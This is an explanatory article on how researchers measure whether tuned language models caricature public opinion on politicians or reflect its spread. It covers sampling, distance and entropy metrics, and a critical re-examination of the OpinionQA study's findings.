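# Do preference-tuned language models give one dominant opinion on politicians or reflect the spread of public views?

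## What is the difference between a modal and a distributional opinion?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their users ask them about politics. Researchers also ask the models questions from opinion polls, with the same options that the polls' respondents saw, and compare the models' answers with the respondents'. The comparison makes sense because a model assigns a probability to each possible answer instead of storing a single one, and a set of probabilities has the same form as a poll result.

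Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found that one model tuned on human feedback put more than 99% of its probability on approving of Joe Biden. They described the model as close to a caricature of the groups it resembled. It is hard to establish whether tuned models in general give one dominant opinion on a politician when the public holds several, because the result depends largely on how a model arrives at an answer and exactly what the researcher asked.

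### From next words to an opinion distribution

A language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token a probability of coming next, with the probabilities adding up to one. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, objects to the common description of this as predicting the best next word, because the model outputs the whole distribution and choosing a word from it is a separate step. Aboulalaâ compares that step to throwing a dart at random at a line of length one, divided into one piece per token, each as long as its token's probability. The program adds the token the dart hits to the text and starts again.

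A prompt can contain a poll question and stop where the answer letter should come, with A for "approve" and B for "disapprove". If the model assigns a probability of 55% to A and 45% to B, those two figures are its opinion distribution on the question. For a group of people, the opinion distribution is the share of respondents who chose each answer.

A researcher can estimate a model's distribution by asking the question many times and counting the answers. A hundred draws from a 55/45 split will usually give 50 to 60 approvals. The other common method is to read the probabilities of the answer letters, ignore every other token, and rescale what remains to 100%, as Santurkar and colleagues did. The two methods agree when the letter is the first thing the model writes. They can give different results in newer models that write out a chain of reasoning first, because the letter's probability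 then depends on that reasoning. For those models, counting repeated answers is the more direct measure.

Sampling temperature changes the lengths of the pieces before the dart flies. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Lower temperatures make likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely, while higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, and the model gives that token every time, which is called greedy decoding. With a 55/45 split, the share of approvals is about 52% at a temperature of 2, 60% at 0.5, 88% at 0.1, and 100% in the limit. A researcher who queried this model at temperature zero would record unanimous approval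 even though the model's distribution is nearly even, so a report that a model "always" approves of someone is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

Raising the temperature is a poor way to recover lost disagreement. A model with 99% on "approve" would need a temperature of about 23 to return to a 55/45 split, and temperature acts on the entire vocabulary. At that setting, a token that had been a billion times less likely than "approve" becomes about 40% as likely, and the reply becomes incoherent. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had the same problem with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They instructed it to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. In some of their tests, the leading answer was around a million times likelier than the runner-up.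 Turning that gap into a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, but the programming interface allows a maximum of 2.

### Where the probabilities come from

Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, adjusting it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This training rewards the model for matching frequencies, so if writers continue a sentence one way 45% of the time, the model does best by giving that continuation a probability of 45%. However, a base model makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which was given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which starts from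 the same base, answered with Bush's name and dates in two sentences.

The difference between those two models is post-training, which means all training after the base model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers assemble prompts with good replies and train the model to reproduce the replies, using the same next-token method as before. This teaches the model to answer a question instead of adding more text of the same kind.

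In preference tuning, people or other models choose the better of two replies to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives any reply a single score. The language model then writes replies to further prompts, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a reward model, and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to that of the rejected one.

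Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where a reply is rewarded if it passes a test, such as matching the known solution to a mathematics problem. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every training stage of a fully open model in *Olmo 3*, from base training through SFT and DPO to this kind of reinforcement learning. They released the version of the model from each stage, so anyone can ask it the same poll question before and after each step.

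The labels "preference-tuned" and "base" are less precise than they sound. According to Lambert, the preference pairs for Olmo 3 set replies from a large Qwen model against replies from a very small one. The large model's reply counts as the preferred one, so a person need not have compared the two. Ettinger and colleagues also deliberately mixed instruction data and reasoning traces with raw text in the later training of the Olmo 3 base model, so a base model from 2025 may already have some of a tuned model's habits.

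### One approval question, three models

Suppose a poll asks whether people approve of a politician, and 55% approve while 45% disapprove. A researcher asks three hypothetical models the same question 100 times each at a temperature of 1.

| Model | "Approve" | "Disapprove" | Sets out both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| One-answer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-sided | 0 | 0 | 100 |

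The proportional model expresses a distributional view because its answers, when it is asked repeatedly, vary in roughly the proportions found in the population. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define a distributionally pluralistic model the same way, as one that is as likely to give a certain answer as its reference population is. A distributional view is visible only across many replies, so a user who asks once and reads "approve" cannot tell whether the proportional model or the one-answer model wrote it.

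The one-answer model gives the modal view, the most common answer in a group, as if everyone in the group held it. On a test that only compared the model's most likely answer with the public's, it would do exactly as well as the proportional model, but it leaves out the 45% who disagree. For polls, a caricature is an opinion distribution like this one, which matches a group's modal view and omits the disagreement within the group.

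How much a model caricatures opinion depends on the group it is compared with. If 90% of the politician's own party approve, a model that approves in 100 replies out of 100 gives a mild caricature of party members and a gross one of the country. *CoMPosT* (2023) uses "caricature" differently, for simulated people whose defining traits a model exaggerates beyond what the topic calls for. That kind of caricature can show up in a single reply, whereas lost disagreement shows up only across several.

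A lean is a shift in the model's average answer towards one political side, however spread out its answers are. If 55 out of 100 people approve of this politician, a model that answers "approve" 70 times and "disapprove" 30 times leans towards the politician by 15 points but still shows plenty of disagreement. The one-answer model approves all 100 times, which also shifts the average, so on a single question with two options its caricature of the public counts as a lean too.

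The two-sided model always replies that supporters point to one thing and critics to another. It gives the same answer every time, like the one-answer model, but includes both camps, like the proportional model. In the survey sense, it is neither modal nor distributional. Its answer is not the most common one in the population, since the poll did not offer it, and its replies do not divide between approval and disapproval. Sorensen and colleagues treat an answer that covers the range of reasonable views as a separate kind of pluralism, suited to long replies rather than a choice between short ones.

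*PoliticsBench* (2026), which took models through political scenarios in extended roleplay, found them noncommittal on many topics. When they reasoned about a scenario, most argued both sides before settling on a compromise. A questionnaire can hide this tendency. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) points out that a model that would tell a real user it has no opinions must still pick an option on a multiple-choice form, and the researcher then records that pick as a preference. If a model would set out both sides 98 times in 100 and answer "approve" twice, a method that counts only the listed options will report 100% approval.

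Partly for this reason, "opinion" is only shorthand when applied to a model. Santurkar and colleagues say they do not regard models as having opinions of their own, only as reflecting those of the people involved in making them. Aboulalaâ stresses that a high probability means a continuation is typical of the text a model has learned from, and that no term in the training objective refers to whether a statement is true. A probability of 99% on "approve" therefore does not measure strength of conviction.

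### Three ways of asking

Researchers put political questions to models in three ways that are easy to confuse. The simplest is to ask the question with no further context. The model then gives its default answer, which is the closest to what an ordinary user would get and is most naturally compared with the views of the public as a whole.

Persona prompting tells the model to answer as a described person or as a member of some group. Santurkar and colleagues did this by adding to the prompt an earlier survey answer about party membership, a short biographical statement, or an instruction to pretend to be a Democrat. Answers given as a Democrat should be compared with those of real Democrats. If a model told to speak as a Democrat approves of a Democratic president every time, its answers may caricature Democrats, but this alone is not evidence of what it would answer by default.

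The remaining way is to ask for an estimate of what people think. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, gave sixteen models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, a description of a population and a survey question, and in most cases asked directly for the percentage that would choose each option. Each such reply contains a whole distribution and is a factual claim that can be checked against a poll. The one-answer model can still correctly estimate that 55% of the public approve, just as a person can vote for a candidate they expect to lose.

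An estimate cannot stand in for the answer a model would give. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) tested this with questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll of attitudes. Three open models predicted the views of particular national groups, and each prediction was taken twice, once from the probabilities of the answer letters and once from percentages the model wrote out. The two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of the questions. On those questions, the choice of method would change which view a researcher reported as the model's leading answer, even if the researcher ignored the spread.

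## How can a caricature be told apart from a political lean?

A model's answers about a politician can favour one side more than the public does, and they can leave out the public's disagreement. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, reports that studies of AI stand-ins for survey respondents have found that they represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate how much people disagree. A single figure for the distance between a model's answers and a poll's combines these two faults. To separate them, a researcher needs to know where the model's answers lie, how widely they spread, and whether they cluster on the most common answer in the group the model is meant to represent.

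The rest of this section uses one invented example. A pollster asks a group of people whether they approve of a politician, and a researcher asks two models the same question.

| | Strongly approve | Somewhat approve | Somewhat disapprove | Strongly disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Model A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

### Getting the distribution out of a model

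When researchers estimate a model's distribution of answers from the probabilities of the answer letters, a letter may be missing because APIs list only the most likely tokens. Santurkar and colleagues gave a missing letter either the lowest listed probability or the total unlisted probability, whichever was smaller. This is the highest probability the letter could have had, so the method tends to overstate the spread of the model's answers.

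Their survey questions also had a "refused" option, which has no place on a scale from approval to disapproval, so they left it out, rescaled the other options to 100%, and reported the model's refusal rate separately. Without that separate figure, a model that refused nine times out of ten could look exactly like Model A.

Rescaling can also hide that a model barely answered the question. Santurkar and colleagues therefore checked how much probability fell on the answer letters before rescaling, and found at least 30% on average. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) did not rescale. Its model with no training for the task gave the valid answers almost no probability, so the measured distance from the human answers could not rise above 0.5 on a scale that should reach 1. Such a model would have scored better than one that chose options nobody in the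 poll had chosen.

Counting repeated answers avoids some of these difficulties but adds sampling error. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, had models write out 30 answers at a time. They calculated that 30 draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by an average total variation distance of 0.115. For the invented group, the expected error is about 0.11 with 30 draws, 0.06 with 100 and 0.02 with 1,000. Small samples also make it hard to tell near-unanimity from unanimity. For example, 100 draws from Model A contain no "somewhat approve" answers 37% of the time.

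The result also depends on how the researcher combines the draws. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compared keeping each simulated respondent's most common answer, drawing one of the respondent's answers at random, and pooling all of them. For GPT-5.4-mini on one survey item, this choice made little difference to the effect of changing the prompt, because the respondents still differed from one another. A model's default answer doesn't come from a set of differing respondents, so keeping only Model B's most common answer would turn its whole distribution into a unanimous "somewhat approve".

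### Distance on an ordered scale

Total variation distance is the simplest way to compare two distributions, $P$ and $Q$. It adds up the differences between their shares for each option and halves the sum:

$$TV(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. It is 0.54 for Model A, so 54% of the model's probability would have to move to other answers to match the group's distribution. For Model B it is 0.30.

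Total variation distance ignores how far apart answers are on a scale. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a group in which everyone answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and a model that always answers "not at all" are both at a distance of 1 from this group, although "a fair amount" is much closer to the group's answer. A test would have the same problem if it treated a shift from strong to mild approval like a shift from strong approval to strong disapproval.

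Wasserstein distance multiplies each bit of probability by the number of steps it has to move, and takes the cheapest way of moving everything. On a four-point scale, the two models in that example are at distances of 1 and 3. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate*, write it for $N$ ordered options as

$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left|\sum_{j=1}^{i}(P_j - Q_j)\right|$$

Each term in the outer sum is the amount of probability that must cross the boundary between one option and the next. To match Model A's distribution to the group's, 0.54 must cross the boundary between strong and mild approval, 0.20 the boundary between approval and disapproval, and 0.05 the last boundary, for a total of 0.79. For Model B, the amounts are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.15, for a total of 0.75.

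Santurkar and colleagues turn this distance into an alignment score, which for a single question is

$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{W(P,Q)}{N-1}$$

They average it over all the questions in a test. $N$ is the number of answer options, not counting refusal, and $N-1$ is the greatest possible distance, reached when all the probability moves from one end of the scale to the other. The score therefore runs from 0 to 1. If a question lists "neither" as its last option, they place that answer in the middle of the scale.

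Model A's alignment with the group is 1 − 0.79/3, or about 0.74, and Model B's is 0.75, so the two models score nearly the same. When all the probability has to move in one direction, Wasserstein distance equals the difference between the average answers. With the options numbered from 1 to 4, the group's average is 1.80, Model A's is 1.01 and Model B's is 2.55. Model A has moved 0.79 towards approval and Model B 0.75 towards disapproval. The score does not show the direction of the move, or whether the answers shifted together or became concentrated on one option.

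The choice of distance measure can also change the conclusion. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the answers of three base models with those of seven populations, and tested whether each model came closer to the humans than a uniform distribution, which gives every option an equal share. The models came closer in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 by total variation distance. The models had put their probability near the right options without matching the exact shares.

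### Why a high score can mislead

On the invented item, a model that picked one of the four options at random would have an alignment of 0.77 with the group, higher than either Model A or Model B. The same problem occurs in real tests. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put US census questions to 43 models. After correcting for the models' tendency to favour certain answer letters, they found that most of the answers were close to uniform. The models therefore seemed to best represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by their alignment with the percentages that an Olmo model wrote out. Mongolian respondents' answers were nearly uniform, and Mongolia ranked second even though the model had been trained on almost no Mongolian text.

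A score is easier to interpret when the researcher also reports what random answers and real people would get. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) measured the Wasserstein distance from the original respondents' answers. The distance was 0.031 for a fresh sample drawn from those respondents and 0.178 for uniform answers. The best result from prompting a model without training it on surveys was 0.138, much closer to random answering than to a second sample of people.

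Improvements need the same care because, as Jang and colleagues warn, almost any added spread reduces the total variation distance of a model whose answers have collapsed. If a researcher replaced half of Model A's answers with random ones, its distance from the group would fall from 0.54 to about 0.25. That would be lower than Model B's distance, even though the change added only noise.

Accuracy is an even worse test for caricature, because caricature can raise it. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models predict how individual respondents in twelve countries had answered the World Values Survey. Always giving each question's most common answer is right 52.6% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. Using the most common answer in each country raises this to 63.2%, higher than any model in the study, even though everyone in a country is then predicted to give the same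 answer to a question.

### Measuring the spread

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread over the options:

$$H(P) = -\sum_i P_i \ln P_i$$

Entropy, measured in nats when calculated with the natural logarithm, is zero when one answer has all the probability. For four options, its maximum is 1.39 nats, when each has a quarter. The group's entropy is 1.16 nats, Model A's is 0.06 and Model B's is 1.34. Dividing entropy by its maximum gives normalised entropy, which can be compared across questions with different numbers of options. On the World Values Survey, Liu and colleagues found an average normalised entropy of 0.77 for people, but 0.17 to 0.51 for the letter probabilities of three tuned models.

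Like total variation distance, entropy takes no account of the order of the options. A model split evenly between "strongly approve" and "strongly disapprove" has an entropy of only 0.69 nats, less than the group's, even though it depicts a far more polarised public. Dispersion retention catches this, because it uses the standard deviation of the numbered answers:

$$\text{dispersion retention} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

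The polarised model scores 1.72, Model A 0.11 and Model B 1.12. A value below 1 means the model has less spread than humans, and a value above 1 means it has more. Ziaei points out that a model scoring 0.5 keeps half the human spread but only a quarter of the variance, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. The base model in that study, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 1.22, so a model without post-training can have more spread than humans.

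Ziaei ran the main tests at temperature zero. This worked because the models answered as thousands of different described people, so answers could vary from one simulated person to the next. A model's default answer does not vary at temperature zero, so its dispersion retention would always be zero.

A cruder method is to count the questions to which a model always gives the same answer. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found 10 such questions out of 193 for a model without a persona. The count is easy to understand, but it depends on how many times the researcher asks each question. If asked 100 times, Model A would have about a 63% chance of answering "somewhat approve" at least once, in which case the question would not be counted.

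### The sharpening test

A model's answers caricature a group only if they collapse onto the answer that the group itself favours. Lost spread alone is not enough, because a model that always answered "strongly disapprove" would also have no spread, though hardly anyone in the group holds that view.

Santurkar and colleagues test for this by sharpening the group's distribution of answers until nearly all of it falls on the most common answer. They use the formula for sampling temperature, but apply it to the people's answers instead of the model's. At a temperature of 0.1, the invented group's 45% for "strongly approve" grows to about 92%. At 0.001, the setting they used, it is effectively 100%. They then calculate the model's alignment with both the real group and the sharpened one. If the model is closer to the sharpened version, it resembles a group in which everyone holds the most common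 view.

| | Group | Model A | Model B | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer (1 to 4) | 1.80 | 1.01 | 2.55 | 2.50 |
| Alignment with the group | 1 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Alignment with the sharpened group | 0.73 | 0.997 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Total variation distance from the group | 0 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.16 | 0.06 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| Dispersion retention | 1 | 0.11 | 1.12 | 1.28 |

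Model A's alignment with the group rises from 0.74 to 0.997 when the group's opinions are sharpened, meaning concentrated on their most common answer. Model A's own answers have almost no spread, so it is a caricature of the group. Model B leans towards disapproval but keeps its spread, and the same sharpening lowers its alignment from 0.75 to 0.48.

Model A's average has also moved, because the group's most common answer is at the end of the scale. But a caricature can occur without a lean. If a group's answers on a five-point scale were 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, a model that always chose the middle option would match the group's average but show none of its disagreement. A researcher who looked only for political bias would miss this.

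Model B is harder to judge from a single item because its figures are close to those for random answers, so more questions would help. If the model has a political lean, it should rate this politician's opponents more favourably than their supporters and critics together do, whatever the order of the options. Random answers would average near the midpoint for every politician. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) measures lean over 1,506 questions by subtracting a model's alignment with Republicans from its alignment with Democrats. The difference was 0.073 for a model with extra training on left-leaning economic material and 0.008 for one trained on right-leaning material. This score shows which way a model leans, but it cannot replace a measure of spread, because a model that caricatured Democrats would also have a positive score.

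Sharpening is least reliable when opinion is closely divided, because it turns a 51/49 split into unanimity for the leading side, and a small polling error could misidentify that side. On such a question, a researcher should check whether the result still holds after swapping the two leading answers.

### What a test must report

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026) sets out general standards for research of this kind. A claim that a model caricatures opinion on a politician needs at least these details:

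- Reference population and date. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), for instance, gives its population as US adults, its dates as February 17–23, 2026, and its margin of error as 1.6 percentage points for 5,119 respondents. Grief-Albert and colleagues had to compare models trained on text from as late as 2024 or 2025 with a survey from September 2019. A gap like that is a serious problem for approval ratings, which can change within months.

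- Exact wording, including the order of the options and any persona. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes evidence that even minor changes in a prompt's formatting can have dramatic effects on the results.

- Refusals, for people as well as models. Pew Research Center (2026) counts skipped questions online, refusals by telephone and, unless "not sure" was an option, telephone answers of "don't know" all as "no answer". A model's refusal may instead come from training to avoid taking sides. Researchers should also report replies that fit none of the options. Grief-Albert and colleagues could use only 79% to 87% of their base models' free-text replies.

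- Number of samples, with the temperature and the method of combining them. If the researcher read the letter probabilities instead, the report should give the share of probability that fell on valid answers.

- Comparison with the base model. Without one, a narrow distribution might be due to the original training text or the question, and nobody can attribute it to tuning. The two models may also need different prompts. Grief-Albert and colleagues gave their base models an unfinished interview to continue and their tuned models an instruction to simulate a participant, so the prompt changed along with the training. For the leading commercial models, outside researchers usually cannot make the comparison at all, because the companies do not release the base versions.

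## What did the 2023 survey study find, and does its method hold up?

Santurkar and colleagues took their questions from the American Trends Panel, a standing group of about 10,000 US adults who answer Pew Research Center's surveys. They turned 15 surveys from 2017 to 2021 into OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions with answers from all respondents and from 60 demographic groups. The surveys cover topics such as guns, driverless cars, food, privacy and family life. Only 112 of the questions are categorized as political issues, so the study's averages mostly reflect answers on other topics.

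The study put its survey questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The models ranged from 350 million to 178 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Four were base models, and five had been tuned in some way. In the default test, each prompt consisted of a question, its lettered options in Pew's order and the word "Answer:", with no persona.

None of the models matched the public well. On average across all the questions, each of the 60 groups was closer to the views of the whole population than any model was. Most models matched the public about as closely as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

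### More than 99% for Joe Biden

Santurkar and colleagues found the most lopsided answers in text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model they describe as trained with RLHF. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, even though people give varied answers on contentious topics such as gun rights. When the researchers applied the sharpening test to the contentious questions, they found that the model's answers had converged on the most common views among liberals and moderates. They found this pattern in none of the other eight models.

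"Typically" leaves room for exceptions. As an example of their method, Santurkar and colleagues show the model's probabilities for answers to a question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The model gives 55% to "a great deal", 45% to "a fair amount", and about two parts in a million to "not too much" and "not at all" combined. The example prompt allows for a Democratic persona, so this may not be the model's default answer. It still shows that a model can split its probability between two degrees of agreement and give almost none to disagreement.

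The study's example of a caricature is an approval rating above 99% for Joe Biden. It includes neither the question nor the other models' answers, but Pew's records provide some of the missing information. Pew asked whether people approved or disapproved of "the way Joe Biden is handling his job as president". Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 95 September 2021 Final Topline* (2021) lists four surveys with this question, and only the one from July 8–18, 2021 is also in OpinionQA. In that survey of 10,221 adults, 55% approved, 43% disapproved and 2% gave no answer.

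Pew Research Center's *Biden Loses Ground With the Public on Issues* (2021) gives the July figures by party. The table below adds two alignment scores for this one question, one for a model that puts 99% on "approve" and one for a coin toss. It counts everyone who did not approve as disapproving.

| Group, July 2021 | Approved | Alignment of a model at 99% | Alignment of a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
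| All adults | 55% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Democrats | 92% | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Independents | 54% | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 17% | 0.18 | 0.67 |

The 99% figure therefore greatly overstates Biden's approval among the American public, but only slightly overstates it among Democrats. We also can't tell from the Biden answer which group's views the model had converged on, because approval was the most common answer among Democrats, independents and the country as a whole. The evidence that the model converged on the views of liberals and moderates comes from the wider set of contentious questions.

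The result also depends on the date of the poll used for comparison. By September 13–19, 2021, 44% of adults approved of Biden's performance and 53% disapproved. The same model answer would contradict the most common public view in that poll, although it would still agree with 83% of Democrats.

The example also doesn't show what tuning changed. The base model, davinci, is the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI described in 2020, before Biden took office, so its training text contained nothing about his performance as president. Santurkar and colleagues did not publish davinci's answer, and even if they had, any difference from text-davinci-003's answer might only reflect the later model's newer training text.

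### Scores by political ideology

The table below gives average scores over all 1,498 questions. Its last two columns subtract a model's alignment with very conservative people from its alignment with liberals, so a positive figure means the model is closer to liberals. For the final column, Santurkar and colleagues repeated the test with the answer options shuffled.

| Model | Type | Very conservative | Moderate | Liberal | Gap | Gap, options shuffled |
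|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | Base | 0.811 | 0.822 | 0.798 | −0.013 | −0.022 |
| davinci | Base | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.774 | +0.002 | −0.010 |
| j1-grande | Base | 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.786 | −0.019 | −0.012 |
| j1-jumbo | Base | 0.797 | 0.814 | 0.792 | −0.005 | −0.016 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Tuned | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.788 | +0.010 | −0.022 |
| text-ada-001 | Tuned | 0.702 | 0.706 | 0.696 | −0.006 | −0.007 |
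| text-davinci-001 | SFT | 0.697 | 0.716 | 0.715 | +0.018 | +0.044 |
| text-davinci-002 | SFT | 0.734 | 0.763 | 0.767 | +0.033 | +0.055 |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.721 | +0.060 | +0.069 |

Santurkar and colleagues describe a shift towards liberals in OpenAI's tuned models. The ranking of the groups did shift that way, but text-davinci-003 is further than davinci from every group, including liberals. Its score fell from 0.774 to 0.721 for liberals and about twice as much, from 0.772 to 0.661, for the very conservative.

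The table does not support blaming RLHF alone for these results, because models can become less representative without it. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples, and its score for liberals is slightly lower than that of text-davinci-003. The small model text-ada-001, for which the researchers list no training details, scores about 0.7 with every ideological group and shows almost no ideological lean. Santurkar and colleagues report extreme concentration on a single answer, and a match to modal views, only for text-davinci-003.

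The comparison of davinci with text-davinci-003 is also weak because the two models differ in more than tuning. Text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI built on a different model, code-davinci-002, that was not among the nine. The AI21 pair is closer to a before-and-after test, because j1-grande-v2-beta is a tuned version of j1-grande. Tuning lowered that model's score for the very conservative by 0.027 and left its score for liberals almost unchanged. But the researchers could not rule out that AI21 had already given j1-grande some instruction tuning. Later studies of open models can compare the stages of training directly.

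OpenAI's tuned models best matched groups that were liberal, well educated, well paid and mostly not religious. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that these groups resembled the workers who rated replies for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. Those workers were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or older. The researchers warn against concluding that the raters' opinions passed into the models, since OpenAI has not disclosed the data or workforce behind its commercial products.

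Assigning personas improved alignment only a little. On 500 questions that often divide the groups, the researchers used three different prompts to tell each model which group to represent, and kept the best result for each question. With this advantage, text-davinci-003 reached an alignment of 0.767 with Democrats and 0.748 with Republicans. The supervised text-davinci-002 did better with both, at 0.817 and 0.812. For most models, prompting raised all groups' scores by similar amounts, so the groups that a model matched poorly by default still had lower scores than the others.

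### Letters and the order of answers

A model may choose "A" because of the letter rather than the answer beside it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this bias by asking their census questions with the answers in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders, and counting how often each model chose A. With two options, a model that chose by content alone would choose A half the time. All 43 models differed substantially from the expected rate, and tuning did not reduce the bias.

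The small models seem to favour A because of the letter itself. When the researchers relabelled option B as "I", which begins even more English sentences than "A", the small models switched to favouring I. The models also still favoured A when it came later in the list, whereas people filling in surveys tend to favour whatever comes first. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) likewise found that the models' biases on survey questions generally differ from people's.

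A serious objection to the Biden example is that the model could have been choosing option A regardless of what it said. Pew's wording puts approval before disapproval, and Santurkar and colleagues kept Pew's order, so "approve" was presumably option A. A model that always chose A would give Biden 100% approval in that order and 0% with the options reversed, an average of 50%. A model with a real tendency to approve would stay near 99% in both orders. Santurkar and colleagues do not report the Biden result with the options reversed.

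The study repeated the whole test with the answer options shuffled, and the results make it unlikely that a preference for certain answer letters explains the political lean. If text-davinci-003 had been choosing by letter, shuffling would have spread its choices across the answers and left it no closer to one ideological group than another. Instead, the gap between its closeness to liberals and its closeness to the very conservative grew slightly, from 0.060 to 0.069. The gaps for the two supervised davinci models grew more, which suggests that a preference for certain letters had made their lean look smaller in the original test.

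The lean of AI21's tuned model reversed when the answer options were shuffled. It was 0.010 closer to liberals in Pew's order and 0.022 closer to the very conservative in shuffled order. Santurkar and colleagues say that the overall trends were unchanged, which is true of OpenAI's davinci models but not of this one.

Shuffling the answer options also changed how closely the models matched the public overall. The supervised text-davinci-001 then scored 0.666, text-davinci-003 scored 0.682 and text-davinci-002 scored 0.710. The supervised models' scores for moderates fell by about 0.05, compared with 0.02 for text-davinci-003, so their answers had depended more on the original order. The researchers point out that some of the fall may have occurred because Pew's respondents saw the options in their natural order.

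However, their check is less demanding than that of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. They put each question's answers in one random order and used that order for all the models. With only one order, a model that always chooses A still puts all its probability on one answer. Only averaging over several orders can show whether a model concentrates on an answer or on a letter, and Santurkar and colleagues do not report such an average for text-davinci-003. The evidence for that model's lean is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact 99% on any one question.

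### Base models that answer almost at random

Random answers can get a high alignment score. A coin toss, for example, gets 0.95 on the Biden question. The base models' high scores might also come from random answers.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models gave the most nearly uniform answers to their census questions. One question asks for a person's sex, which splits the population almost evenly, and another asks whether the person has given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. Once the researchers averaged over the possible orders of the answer choices, base models of every size gave answers that were about as spread out on one question as on the other. The spread of tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

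Census questions are an odd test of opinion because a model has no sex or income to report, so an even split across the answer choices might be the sensible response. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the Pew questions from OpinionQA. Every tested model's answers were closer to a uniform distribution than to the answers of any demographic group. The researchers left out OpenAI's models to save money, so this result doesn't cover davinci or text-davinci-003.

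Results in the original study suggest that its base models also spread their probability fairly evenly across the answers. Pew's questions usually include "refused" as a final option, which people chose 1.5% of the time. The four base models gave it between 13% and 21% of their probability. An even split over four answers and a refusal would give it 20%. The most representative model in the study was also the smallest, ada, with 350 million parameters. It is unlikely to have learned the most about American opinion, but it could easily have spread its probability most evenly.

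If so, the base models' high scores are not evidence that they reflected the spread of public views, and the tuned models' lower scores do not show that tuning stopped them from doing so. The base models may never have reflected that spread, at least when asked in this way. Newer base models have done somewhat better with the unfinished interview that Grief-Albert and colleagues used as a prompt.

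Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues go further and suggest that the shift towards liberals could be an artefact. They found a link between alignment and how evenly a group's answers are spread. This explains why Santurkar and colleagues found base models closest to moderates and people on low incomes, whose answers are the most evenly spread of any ideological or income group. It does not explain the results for text-davinci-003 well, because that model's answers are far from evenly spread. Some of the most heavily trained tuned models in the rerun, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models, did not follow the pattern either until the researchers averaged over answer orders.

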